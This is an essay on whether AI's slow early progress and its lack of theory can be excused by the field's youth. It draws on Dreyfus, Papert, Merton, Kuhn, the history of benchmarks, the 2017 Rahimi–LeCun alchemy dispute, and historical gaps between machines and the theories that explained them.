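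Dreyfus had been criticizing AI since the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him to evaluate its AI programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Dreyfus's report compared the field to alchemy, and RAND released it in 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections (Brey, 2001). Dreyfus accepted that the two had shown that computers could solve certain kinds of problems, but found no evidence that their work gave insight into intelligence itself. He also saw signs of stagnation in translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving (*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, 2018).

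He drew a much stronger conclusion from this. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them. Significant progress in the others would require an entirely different kind of computer, more like the brain. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) limited the argument to digital computers and allowed that someone might build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like those of a human being. In a sympathetic preface to the book, the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger noted that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers rather than as normal for very hard problems.

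The first-step fallacy is assuming that a method will reach its goal because it had an early success. Concluding from an early stall that a method will never reach its goal is close to the same mistake in reverse. Researchers would probably have got stuck at some point whether or not the method could eventually succeed.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, argued in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that the stagnation was an illusion. He compared the field to aviation. At the beginning of the twentieth century, inventors built whole aeroplanes and flew them. By the 1960s, a metallurgist or a mathematician could make a fundamental contribution to aviation without being able to build or fly an aeroplane. He thought AI was going the same way: "The sign of its maturity is the emergence of specific technical problems." An outsider who judges every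 project by how intelligent the resulting machine is will see less and less progress as researchers move on to such problems.

Dreyfus cited a robot at MIT that took minutes to pick up a block as a reason to doubt that a robot could ever play ping-pong. Papert explained that the delay came from the electronic eye, which the researchers had chosen because it made their programs easy to write and change. They were studying methods of machine vision and could have bought a faster eye at any time. They cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's paper was in press.

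Papert also accused Dreyfus of using old evidence. Dreyfus had emphasized a ten-year-old's 1960 victory over a chess program, which Papert attributed to bugs. While another of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a newer program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. When a newsletter printed the game beside his remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess, Dreyfus protested that the remark had been a statement of fact, not a prediction. That was a reasonable defence of the remark, but it left him with less evidence for his claim about what computers would never do.

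The aviation comparison is weaker than it looks because aviation specialists already had aeroplanes that flew, and could test a new alloy by whether it made a better aeroplane. AI researchers in 1968 had no working general intelligence to improve. Researchers can also specialize in a field that is making no progress toward its goal, as alchemists did when they worked on their many technical problems. We should expect specialized work in a maturing science, but such work isn't enough to show that a science is maturing. The improvement in chess programs was better evidence, but only of progress in chess.

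Papert also described the field as young or maturing depending on what he had to explain. He blamed the undeveloped state of "the young science of Artificial Intelligence" for the fact that nobody could say clearly how chess differs from checkers as a programming problem, but he called the field maturing to explain why outsiders saw little progress. Both descriptions could be true, since a field can mature in some respects before others, but he offered no way to tell which applied where.

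His best argument was that even if programs had failed because the tasks were too hard for the machines of the day, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might still succeed. He thought a truly intelligent system would have to be large, and that shortages of money and talented people were holding the field back more than any fundamental limit.

### Who was right

Dreyfus's conclusion was wrong. He put chess and Go in one of two areas he thought digital computers could not handle, but computers have since beaten the world champions at both games. They also translate, recognize images and prove theorems. As late as 2012, he saw no reason to think AI was possible. A deep network won the ImageNet contest that year.

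A partial defense of Hubert Dreyfus is that he was attacking one approach. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two rival schools of early AI, one that used logic and another that used statistics and modelled itself on the brain. The logical school dominated the field when he wrote, and its methods did not lead to the language models of 2026. On that he was largely right. But his argument covered digital computers in general, and neural networks run on digital computers. His own book explains that a digital machine can simulate any process that can be described precisely enough, but he thought simulating the brain this way would take far too long. Papert was closer to right on that point, since by Davidson's figures computation was about a hundred billion times cheaper in 2020 than in 1956.

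Papert expected AI to succeed but was wrong about how. He dismissed as romantics the people who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organizing machines. A deep network starts with random parameters and acquires its abilities through training, which is much closer to what they had in mind than to the carefully designed programs he favoured. So Papert and the outsider who expected failure both misjudged where progress would come from, despite Papert's greater technical knowledge.

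Dreyfus's logical point still holds, because success on one task doesn't show that the same method will reach the final goal. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* includes both the chess computer Deep Blue and GPT-3 among the systems that people had hailed as steps towards general AI. That description was mostly wrong for Deep Blue but has proved much more accurate for GPT-3, because developers built the systems of 2026 largely by extending the same approach.

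A forecaster in 2020 could have seen some of the difference. Deep Blue could only play chess, and adapting it to another task would have meant rebuilding most of it. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic although its developers had trained it only to predict text, and larger models of the same kind had been getting better at many tasks at once. This range would have been surprising if the method had suited only one narrow problem, so it was real evidence of further progress, but much weaker evidence that the method would go all the way to AGI.

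## Does time alone make a science mature?

A field's age is a poor predictor of what it will achieve, but its youth might still explain why it has achieved so little. Sociologists and psychologists argued about this long before machine learning researchers did, because critics kept comparing their subjects with physics. They usually replied that physics had had much longer to develop.

### Hours of work

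The sociologist Robert Merton (1949), in *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range*, made the classic defence of a science on the grounds that it is young. He thought his colleagues were wrong to measure themselves against physicists, because two sciences that exist at the same time need not be equally mature. He wrote that "billions of man-hours of sustained, disciplined, and cumulative research" separated physics from sociology. He suggested that sociology was perhaps not ready for its Einstein because it had not yet found its Kepler.

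He made a similar reply to people who expected sociologists to end war and poverty. Physicians in 1655 could not identify or cure coronary thrombosis, but it would have been wrong to conclude that medicine had no future. This is fair, though it would protect a hopeless field as well as a promising one. An astrologer in 1655 could also have said that his subject needed more time. (The philosopher Imre Lakatos later argued for similar leniency towards new lines of research.)

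Merton judged a science's maturity by how much work had gone into it rather than by its age, so a century in which a dozen people study a subject hardly brings it closer to maturity. He also thought the work had to be cumulative, and he knew that it often wasn't. Over about 150 years, eminent physicians had each invented a complete theory of disease before anyone had gathered the evidence for one. Early sociologists invented theories of society just as prematurely, and their followers split into rival schools. More work of this kind would have produced more schools without making sociology more mature.

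His remedy was to work on theories narrow enough to test. One such theory holds that people judge their misfortunes by comparing them with their neighbours'. It predicts that a family with serious losses in a disaster may feel fairly lucky if others nearby have lost more, whereas common sense suggests that the more a family loses, the more deprived it will feel. Researchers found that the feeling of being better off than others did rise with a family's losses, except among those who had lost the most. Other sociologists can apply the same idea to pay or promotion, so findings can accumulate.

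Merton's defence is therefore strongest for a field whose researchers already build on one another's results but haven't had time to get far. AI is a doubtful case because Brooks's estimate of a million person-years equals two billion hours, at 2,000 hours a year. Merton's "billions" was a figure of speech, but by 2018 AI researchers could hardly say that too few hours had been worked. They could still have said that many of those hours had not been cumulative, but then the problem would be how people worked rather than a lack of time.

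### Psychology and conceptual confusion

Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected the defence for psychology, writing in the late 1940s that its "confusion and barrenness" could not be explained by calling it a "young science". Psychology was then about 70 years old, if we date it, as *A misleading parallel* (Majetschak, 2021) does, from the opening of an institute in Leipzig in 1879. Wittgenstein argued instead that psychologists had experimental methods but confused concepts, so their experiments missed the problems they were meant to solve.

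Majetschak traces the confusion to grammar. "I believe in freedom of will" looks like "I beat the stone", so we assume that believing is also a process, one that happens in the mind. It then seems that psychology should study inner processes by experiment, as physics studies physical ones. But it is hard to say when someone's belief in free will starts or stops, or where it takes place. If belief isn't a process, more years of experiments won't show what kind of process it is.

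Wittgenstein thought psychology was less like early physics than like set theory, where he saw the same confusion alongside methods of proof. *The relevance of Wittgenstein's philosophy of psychology* quotes this comparison. The comparison doesn't quite rule out youth as the cause of the confusion, since Georg Cantor had founded set theory only about five years before the Leipzig institute opened. Early physicists had confused concepts too. Many did not clearly distinguish how hot a thing is from how much heat it contains until Joseph Black separated the two in the eighteenth century, partly by showing that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. Experiments can therefore help clear up a concept. Wittgenstein's defenders could reply that experiments help only when the concept is of the right kind, but Majetschak admits that Wittgenstein never said how anyone should study mental phenomena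 instead.

Early AI researchers had a similar problem with the word "intelligence". In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Bernard Koch and David Peterson describe how the field's founders disagreed about what it meant. John McCarthy looked for intelligence in logical reasoning, Marvin Minsky thought it emerged from many simple parts working together, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to imitate human problem solving. None of them could show that the others were wrong, because they did not agree on what a good theory should do. McCarthy said they tended to have "these separate empires". About thirty years of programming did not settle the matter, and on Wittgenstein's view no further amount would have.

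### Instruments and methods

In 1994 the sociologist Randall Collins gave a different reason for the slow progress of the social sciences. He wanted to explain "rapid-discovery science", in which researchers keep making new discoveries and quickly agree on the older ones. European natural scientists have worked this way since about the seventeenth century. They had done empirical research long before that, so neither time nor observation can be the whole explanation.

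Collins thought that research technology makes a science mature. Scientists acquire a piece of equipment, modify it and use the new version to produce phenomena that nobody has seen before, and each instrument leads to the next. Astronomers recorded the positions of the planets with the naked eye for more than two thousand years, but after 1609 each better telescope let them see something new. Scientists come to agree because they gain more prestige from making the next discovery than from arguing about the last one. Social scientists lacked such a series of instruments, and Collins expected them to stay divided unless they found one. He thought it might come from the close study of everyday interaction or from AI.

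Social scientists now use language models a great deal, but on Collins's account they must also be able to alter their tools. *Tinkering Against Scaling* (2025) recommends that they work with smaller models that an ordinary researcher can manage and take apart. This fits Collins's idea better than querying a company's model, which the company may change or withdraw.

In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt pointed out that some fields move much faster than others, and credited the speed of particle physics and molecular biology to a method he called strong inference. Researchers list rival hypotheses, devise an experiment that will exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat the process with those that remain. Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, retells one of Platt's examples. Physicists wanted to know whether certain particle reactions obey mirror symmetry.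 Three of them thought of an experiment over supper, had the apparatus ready by midnight, and by four in the morning had evidence that the symmetry fails.

The physicists could not have found an answer that quickly through method alone. They already had a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, and knew how to use it. Without one, they might have had the same idea and waited ten years to test it. But a laboratory can also have excellent equipment and never use it to rule out a hypothesis. Platt and Collins each seem to have described part of what makes a field advance quickly, and a field of any age can have either part or neither.

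### Kuhn's idea of maturity

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), treated maturity as a kind of agreement. A mature science has a paradigm, a shared body of knowledge and commitments that defines which problems matter and what counts as a solution. Its members can then do what Kuhn called normal science, solving puzzles within the paradigm. Before a field has a paradigm, its members argue about fundamentals and each tends to start from scratch. When too many problems can't be solved within a paradigm, a revolution may replace it.

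This account gives no figure for how long a field needs to find a paradigm. Computer chess, a subfield of AI, matured long before AI as a whole because it had something like a paradigm almost from the start. As Burfoot points out, an idea counted as a contribution if it made a program win more games. The first program that could play a full game appeared in 1958, the best programs were as good as strong human players by the end of the 1970s, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. When Burfoot wrote in 2011, AI as a whole had no agreed test of a contribution. He noticed that in its standard textbook, the later chapters on language and robotics hardly depended on the earlier ones about search.

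In 2013 the computer scientists Marcello Pelillo and Teresa Scantamburlo asked whether machine learning was mature in Kuhn's sense. They concluded that the answer depends on what "paradigm" means, which is unclear in Kuhn's book (one critic counted 21 senses). They chose a broad reading, in which a paradigm is a deep commitment to beliefs and values, and used the question mainly to examine what machine learning researchers take for granted. Jaime Carbonell had already called machine learning a maturing field in 1992, in the journal *Machine Learning*, and people were still calling it that more than thirty years later.

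Machine learning's values have changed more than once in that time. Pelillo and Scantamburlo (2016), in *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*, quote Vladimir Vapnik's claim that a revolution in statistics took place between 1960 and 1980. Vapnik's theory measures how rich a class of rules is by the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. A straight line can separate three points on a page into two groups in all eight possible ways, if the points are not in a row. No set of four points can be separated in all sixteen ways, so straight lines score three. The theory guarantees good results on new examples only if this score is small compared with the number of training examples. Many researchers in the 1990s therefore preferred simple models. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had 60 million parameters and was trained on about 1.3 million images, so it was far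 too rich for the guarantee to be useful.

Cristianini, in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI's turn to data-driven methods a paradigm shift, and notes that a community often passes on its values through the success stories it chooses to tell. The 2012 contest became one of those stories. But the change was less bitter than Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions would suggest. He thought that rival camps cannot easily settle their differences because they judge results by different standards. *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision* finds that researchers were "eager to accept" the new models, which they could do because both sides already accepted the same test. Researchers who cared most about simplicity or explanation had less reason to be pleased, since the contest measured neither.

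### AI before and after benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed task and dataset on which competing systems are scored. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks, which funders imposed on AI in the 1980s, ended thirty years of stagnation in the field. They read the field's archives, analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, and interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced benchmarking.

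Early AI research had time, talent and money. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963 and continued to give large grants to a few universities with little supervision. Its policy was to fund people rather than projects. Some of its managers could not follow the work they funded, so they watched how nervous each speaker seemed and how the other researchers reacted. The researchers had also agreed not to embarrass one another in front of the agency. In 1984 McCarthy asked the field to adopt better standards, but funding collapsed a few years later when commercial systems failed to do what their makers had promised.

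In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with only a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition in which every team would transcribe the same unseen recordings. The most accurate team would win the grant, and all would have to share their methods. One researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again". At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program that had learned from examples narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules. The next year five more teams entered, and the statistical approach won easily.

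Linguists had dismissed that approach as "dumb engineering" for years, and no argument had changed their minds. The score did, without anyone having to agree on what it means to understand speech. This is a problem for Wittgenstein's view, since the field began to progress while its central concept was as unclear as ever. But researchers had replaced the old problem with one they could measure, leaving the old one unsolved, and the contest would have taught little to somebody who wanted to know what intelligence is.

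Benchmarks then spread to translation, vision and other areas. For about 25 years many methods competed, including decision trees, neural networks and several kinds of statistical model. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so researchers could also credit a method for learning from little data. After 2013 deep learning papers multiplied while the number of papers on other methods stayed roughly flat, so the other methods' share of the field shrank. Tables that reported only accuracy largely replaced the plots. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. If accuracy is all that counts, the safest way to publish is to improve the current best system slightly.

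Kuhn would have found some narrowing normal, because a paradigm works by limiting what researchers pay attention to. The narrowing was also less complete than it looked in 2021, when Koch and Peterson's history ends, since reinforcement learning later returned to the centre of the field.

Their evidence that the field lost variety is better than their evidence that benchmarks rescued it. The papers they counted date from 1993 to 2018, so the counts cannot show what changed when benchmarks arrived in 1987. They rely on documents and memories for that, and people who introduced a policy tend to remember that it worked. IBM researchers had also been building statistical speech recognizers since the 1970s, without DARPA's contest.

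### A similar shift in the citations

In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues examined whether natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language, fits Collins's description of a rapid-discovery science. They reasoned that researchers who agree on the basics spend less effort defending their work against alternatives, and more often use the same few papers and compare their own work with them.

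They hand-labelled 1,969 citations by purpose, such as giving background, using someone's method, or comparing results. They then trained a program on these and some older labelled examples, and ran it on 134,127 citations from nearly forty years of papers.

| What they measured | Correlation with the year |
|---|---|
| Share of citations that only place a paper in context | −0.45 |
| Share of citations that compare or contrast | −0.90 |
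| Yearly citations to a typical paper whose methods or data others use | 0.89 |
| Yearly citations to a typical paper that others compare against | 0.73 |

The change is easiest to see in research on parsing, the task of working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In 1991, authors compared their parsers with various earlier papers, none of which was cited for comparison more than three times that year. By 2000, most authors were comparing their work with the same few papers.

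The program that sorted the citations was not very accurate, averaging about 0.5 across the seven purposes on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Random errors would only blur a trend, but writing habits changed over forty years, and the program may have misread old papers differently from new ones, which could create a false trend. Publishing rules also affect what papers cite. When the main conferences stopped limiting the length of reference lists, around 2010, authors immediately added more citations that merely placed their work in context.

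Jurgens and colleagues argue that shared evaluations and statistical methods borrowed from electrical engineering caused the shift. The timing fits, but anything that grew steadily over the period would correlate with the year just as well, including computing power and the size of the field. Size is a particular worry because Chu and Evans took a similar concentration of citations in large fields as a sign of slower progress. The pattern can therefore mean that a field has agreed on its basics and is moving fast, or that it has become too crowded to change. To tell which, we have to check whether the field's programs got better. Language-processing programs did, so Jurgens and colleagues' interpretation is probably right for those years.

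### Time, institutions or computing power

We can't tell from speech recognition whether contests or faster computers made the difference, because they arrived together. The statistical models that won in 1987 dated from the 1960s, but according to Koch and Peterson, researchers lacked the computers and digital recordings to train these models properly until the 1980s. Comparing fields that had shared tests but differed in other ways helps separate the causes.

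| Problem | What researchers had besides a shared test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1987–88 | An old statistical method and computers that could at last run it | Statistical programs overtook hand-written rules |
| Image recognition, 2012 | Graphics chips and a very large set of labelled pictures | A deep network won by a wide margin |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | Deep learning, after years of contests without it | Google DeepMind largely solved the task on its second entry |
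| Automated planning, up to 2011 | Proofs that the general problem is intractable | Little general progress |
| Predicting the course of people's lives, 2017 | Too little data | The programs did poorly |

In planning, Burfoot writes, researchers shared a standard way of stating problems, such as how to deliver packages with the least fuel, and a standard set of test problems. He suspected that most improvements in score came from designers exploiting quirks of those test problems. The 2017 contest was an attempt to bring benchmarks to sociology, using data on a group of American families. Koch and Peterson still think more benchmarks might help sociologists, who have reached little agreement by other means.

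A shared test was evidently not enough in these cases. Protein structure comes closest to a fair experiment, because biologists had held the same contest every other year since 1994, and the breakthrough came when the tools changed. This favours Collins's explanation. The test still seems to have mattered, because it let biologists tell at once that the new program worked, when they might otherwise have argued about it for years. Even so, Koch and Peterson point out that biologists understood the folding process no better afterwards.

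Neural networks followed much the same pattern. Benchmarks had been running for 25 years before a deep network won decisively. Its design was much like that of a 1989 network, but it had 6,000 times as many parameters. Time mattered because chip makers needed decades to make chips fast enough. If AI researchers had all stopped work from 1990 to 2005, they would have lost a good deal of know-how, but computers would still have become hundreds of times faster.

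Institutions seem to have affected how soon researchers noticed that a method worked, while computing power determined which methods could work. Three decades of waiting, which is what people recommend when they defend a field as young, left AI's schools of thought about as divided as they had been at the start.

### A diagnosis from 2011

Burfoot blamed AI's slow progress on "philosophical limitations, not technical ones". In his view, researchers built tools for tasks they chose themselves and tested them on small sets of hand-labelled examples, when they should have been looking for the best theory of a large body of raw data, as physicists do. He proposed judging theories of language by how far they could compress a huge collection of text.

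Compression is a test of understanding because predictable text needs fewer bits. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one half, an efficient code spends one bit on it, and if the probability was one eighth, it spends three. For a whole text,

length in bits = −Σ log₂ p(next word | words before it)

A model that has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, or that articles about the Red Sox tend to mention the Yankees, will assign higher probabilities to what comes next and so compress the text into a shorter file. Burfoot predicted that if a small community devoted itself to compressing English, its best theory would produce dramatically better results than the specialists' on translation, parsing and other standard tasks. If the theory turned out to be useless for anything but compression, he wrote, people should abandon his whole approach.

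He was largely right about this. Developers train large language models to predict the next word, which by the formula above is the same as learning to compress text. These models translate, summarize and answer questions far better than the specialized programs of 2011. He was also right that large amounts of unlabelled data would be more useful than small labelled sets.

Some details turned out differently from what Burfoot expected. He thought people would refine the theory by hand, adding rules of grammar as they discovered them, but the networks found the regularities themselves. He also wanted to add the size of the model to the length of the compressed file, and expected this to favour models with few parameters. Today's models have a huge number of parameters, but they learn from so much text that the penalty would be small. A model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes,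 which is 0.4% of a 50-terabyte collection of text.

Burfoot's explanation for the slow progress has held up less well than his prediction. He himself said that some researchers had been pursuing almost the right goal since the 1990s. Ronald Rosenfeld scored his models by how well they predicted text, and kept adding new kinds of clue to see which helped. Burfoot thought Rosenfeld gave up too early because he cared mainly about speech recognition, where better predictions brought smaller and smaller gains. But Joshua Goodman, who compared the available techniques systematically, was just as discouraged. He found that the models that predicted best usually needed far more computation and memory, and he headed one section of his paper "Abandon hope, ye who enter here". Both men had a sound way of measuring progress about twenty years before anyone could afford the computers to make full use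 of it.

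## Machines built before the theory that explains them

By 2017 researchers had the computers that Rosenfeld and Goodman had lacked, but they could not explain why their networks worked so well. Defenders of machine learning often reply that this is normal for a young technology, because people tend to build a machine first and develop the theory afterwards.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley won the Test of Time award at NeurIPS for a ten-year-old paper. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers relied more and more on tricks that worked but that nobody properly understood.

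Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who was then at Facebook, found Ali Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. He thought this happened because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complex ones only once they have become important in practice. He wrote that blaming the field for its missing theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz".

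LeCun also thought the demand for theory had already done harm. Nobody could prove that training a neural network would lead to a good solution, so researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with guarantees. The lack of proofs may well have put people off, but it was probably not the only reason, since nobody in 1995 could have trained the 2012 network at a reasonable cost.

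Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that the problem was one of teaching, and that he wasn't asking for more mathematics. Experts like LeCun had built their intuitions by running a huge number of experiments, but a newcomer who saw only whole working systems would think they were magic. Rahimi wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would pass those intuitions on. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, written on behalf of both prizewinners, Recht (2017) added that rigour meant better experiments more than mathematical theory, and that they did not want anyone to invent things more slowly. The post also corrected one of the talk's three examples of unstable training, which had been caused by a software bug. A change to the rounding procedure had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, causing divisions by zero.

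LeCun was therefore defending the use of poorly understood methods that Rahimi had not asked anyone to give up. They still disagreed about whether researchers were to blame for the lack of understanding. If theory always takes time to catch up, researchers in 2017 had done nothing wrong. Rahimi and Recht thought researchers could already have understood much more if they had run the right experiments.

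Batch normalization, one of the tricks in Rahimi's talk, gave a good test of this. It adjusts the numbers that enter a layer so that, over each small batch of examples, they have an average of zero and a standard spread. Engineers had used it since 2015 because it makes training faster and more reliable. Its inventors thought that a layer has trouble learning while the layers before it keep changing its inputs, and that batch normalization helps by keeping those inputs steady.

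Five months after the talk, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization works by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They trained an image-recognition network with batch normalization, but added random noise to the normalized numbers and changed the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the layers' inputs less steady than in a network with no normalization. The network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than one without it, so steady inputs could hardly be the explanation. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the parameters change, which makes larger training steps safe.

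This supports Rahimi and Recht. Any laboratory could have run the noise experiment in 2015, so the field's youth had nothing to do with the original explanation still being the most widely accepted one three years later. But LeCun was right too, since batch normalization was useful even when the explanation for it was wrong.

### LeCun's examples, with dates

LeCun named whole sciences and gave no dates, so the founding works in this table are open to argument.

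| Machine | Theory that came later | Gap | Relevant theory that came earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope, 1608 | Kepler on how its lenses form an image, 1611 | 3 years | Ptolemy on refraction, 2nd century |
| Steam engine, 1712 | Carnot on heat engines, 1824 | 112 years | Torricelli on air pressure, 1640s |
| Aeroplane, 1903 | Joukowski on lift, 1906 | 3 years | Equations of fluid flow, 1840s |
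| Radio, 1895 | Shannon on information, 1948 | 53 years | Maxwell on electromagnetic waves, 1865 |
| Electronic computer, 1945 | Hartmanis and Stearns on the difficulty of computations, 1965 | 20 years | Turing on computability, 1936 |

According to Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics* (2019), LeCun told an audience that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics. Galileo turned a telescope on the sky in 1609, and only two years later Johannes Kepler explained how the lenses form an image and designed a better instrument. Kepler used an approximation that works for small angles because he did not have the exact law of refraction, which Descartes published in 1637. If understanding optics includes knowing how fine a detail a telescope of a given width can show, the wait lasted until 1835, when George Airy worked this out. LeCun's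 example in a talk called *Epistemology of Deep Learning* (2019) was the lens, which is a better one because people had worn spectacles for about 300 years before Kepler explained, in 1604, how they correct sight.

The steam engine fits his claim best. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, although the engines of that period turned only about 0.5% of the heat they used into work. People improved steam engines, and suffered boiler explosions, for more than a century before Sadi Carnot showed that the efficiency of an ideal engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In its later form, his result is

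greatest possible efficiency = 1 − T(cold) ÷ T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100°C and cools it to 20°C therefore cannot convert more than 21% of the heat into work. Engineers could not have discovered this ceiling by trial and error, however many engines they built. Carnot found the principle while still believing that heat is a fluid, and Rudolf Clausius put the theory on a sounder footing in 1850.

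In 2019 LeCun weakened his claim about aircraft, saying that aerodynamics "largely followed the airplane". Scientists had known the equations for the flow of air since the 1840s but could not solve them for a wing. Simpler versions that ignored friction could be badly wrong. In 1752 Jean le Rond d'Alembert had proved that a body moving steadily through a frictionless fluid meets no resistance. The Wright brothers relied on measurements instead, testing about 200 wing shapes in 1901 in a wind tunnel they had built. Martin Kutta published a mathematical treatment of lift in 1902, the year before their first powered flight, and Nikolai Joukowski proved the general theorem in 1906. Designers had to wait until 1918 for Ludwig Prandtl's method of calculating how lift varies along a real wing.

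With radio, the theory of how the machine works came first. James Clerk Maxwell predicted electromagnetic waves in 1865, Heinrich Hertz produced them in his laboratory by 1888, and Guglielmo Marconi sent signals with them in 1895. Claude Shannon's theory of 1948 answers a different question, which is how much information a noisy channel can carry:

capacity in bits per second = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

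B is the range of frequencies the channel carries, and S/N is the signal's strength divided by the noise's. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times as strong as the noise can carry at most about 30,000 bits per second.

Computing followed a similar order. Engineers completed ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1945, and the general theory of how much time and memory a computation needs came about twenty years later. In 1936, Alan Turing had already described a machine that could carry out any computation, but historians disagree about how much his paper influenced the people who built the first electronic computers.

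LeCun was right that some important theory followed each of these machines. But in radio and computing, that theory mainly described the best the machines could achieve, and engineers already knew why they worked. He hopes for a similar theory of limits in AI, "the equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and intelligence", and warns that general theories have limited practical implications. Carnot's formula supports this warning, since it gives the maximum efficiency of a steam engine but not a way to build one that comes close to it.

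These gaps range from three years to 112, so they are little help in predicting how long researchers may have to wait. Deep learning has gone 14 years without a general theory if we count from 2012, longer than two of the five machines did. If we count from the perceptron of 1958, it has gone 68 years, longer than four of them did.

### Practices that never got a theory

We can't infer from LeCun's list how often theory follows practice, because he could only include machines that theory later explained. Physicians bled their patients for some two thousand years, but bleeding didn't cure most diseases, so no later theory could explain why it did. Unlike bloodletting, deep learning plainly works, but some practices that work have also gone without a theory for a very long time. Surgeons began using ether as a general anaesthetic in 1846, and more than 150 years later researchers still had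 no agreed account of how such drugs make people unconscious.

The list also leaves out machines that people built because they had a theory. Albert Einstein described the process behind the laser in 1917, 43 years before anyone built one. "Almost always" is therefore too strong even for successful technologies. To find out by how much, someone would need a list of technologies chosen without knowing how they turned out.

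The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf gives a sympathetic version of LeCun's argument in Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*. He argues that practical knowledge can lead to theory, although people usually imagine the reverse, as when general relativity was applied to satellite navigation. People improved the shapes of ships for thousands of years by experience alone, and physicists found the equations of fluid flow only in the nineteenth century, when engines and higher speeds had made theory more necessary. On this view, AI is in an adolescent phase that many fields have gone through, with much trial and error, confusion and overconfidence.

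Dijkgraaf even defends alchemy, which historians now regard as a useful forerunner of chemistry. But calling today's tinkering a phase implies that the field will mature on its own, as adolescents do, and it may not. If alchemy was the adolescence of chemistry, it lasted about fifteen centuries, and it ended when chemists such as Lavoisier changed their methods, above all by weighing everything that went into and came out of a reaction. Dijkgraaf only hopes that tinkering will lead to deeper understanding, and he warns that alchemists promised far more than they delivered.

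In cryptography, too, people used ciphers for about two thousand years without a theory of what makes one secure, so they often trusted ciphers that their enemies could read. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a theorist's comment on the dispute, compares cryptography before Shannon and the public-key methods of the 1970s to alchemy.

### Whether earlier engineers had science to build on

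Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning, rejects the comparison with telescopes and steam engines. In 2023 he told VentureBeat that earlier engineers built on natural science and so understood the mechanisms they were using. A dam designer can rely on a theory of how water behaves, and the same theory applies to a stream and a large river. Large language models, he said, are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate".

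This history is right about radio but only partly right about steam. Newcomen's engine worked because air pressure pushed a piston into a partial vacuum, and scientists had studied both air pressure and vacuums in the previous century. But nobody in 1712 had a correct theory of heat, and thirteenth-century spectacle makers knew even less about light. Gilbert is also too pessimistic about size, since developers can predict a language model's error from how smoothly it falls as the model grows.

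His objection is stronger when applied to the machine's parts. Newcomen knew what each valve in his engine was for, because he had put it there. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in 2023 that ChatGPT's makers had built only "a process which builds the thing". Developers choose a network's design and its training data, but training sets the parameters, and nobody knows in advance what most of them will do. A theory of deep learning therefore has to explain both how training produces a working network and how the finished network works, and none of the machines LeCun cited presented quite that problem.

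### The case for a theory of deep learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published by Simon and thirteen colleagues in April 2026, argues from five kinds of evidence that such a theory is already emerging. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics, and expect it to predict averages and totals, such as a network's overall error, rather than what happens to each parameter.

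Theorists begin with simplified networks that they can solve exactly. A deep network without its non-linear steps can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, but it still learns in stages and picks up the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks often do something similar. LeCun compared people who stick to methods they can analyse with someone who looks for lost keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are elsewhere. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* replies that starting where the light is good makes sense for anyone who wants to learn the terrain. But exact solutions for simplified networks are useful only if they also apply to ordinary ones, and these apply only in part.

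Theorists also study networks of infinite width, much as physicists derive the behaviour of a gas by assuming infinitely many particles. In one version of this limit, the features a network detects in its inputs hardly change during training. In the other, they keep changing, as they do in the networks people use. Which version applies depends on how strongly the theorist scales down the network's output as the width grows.

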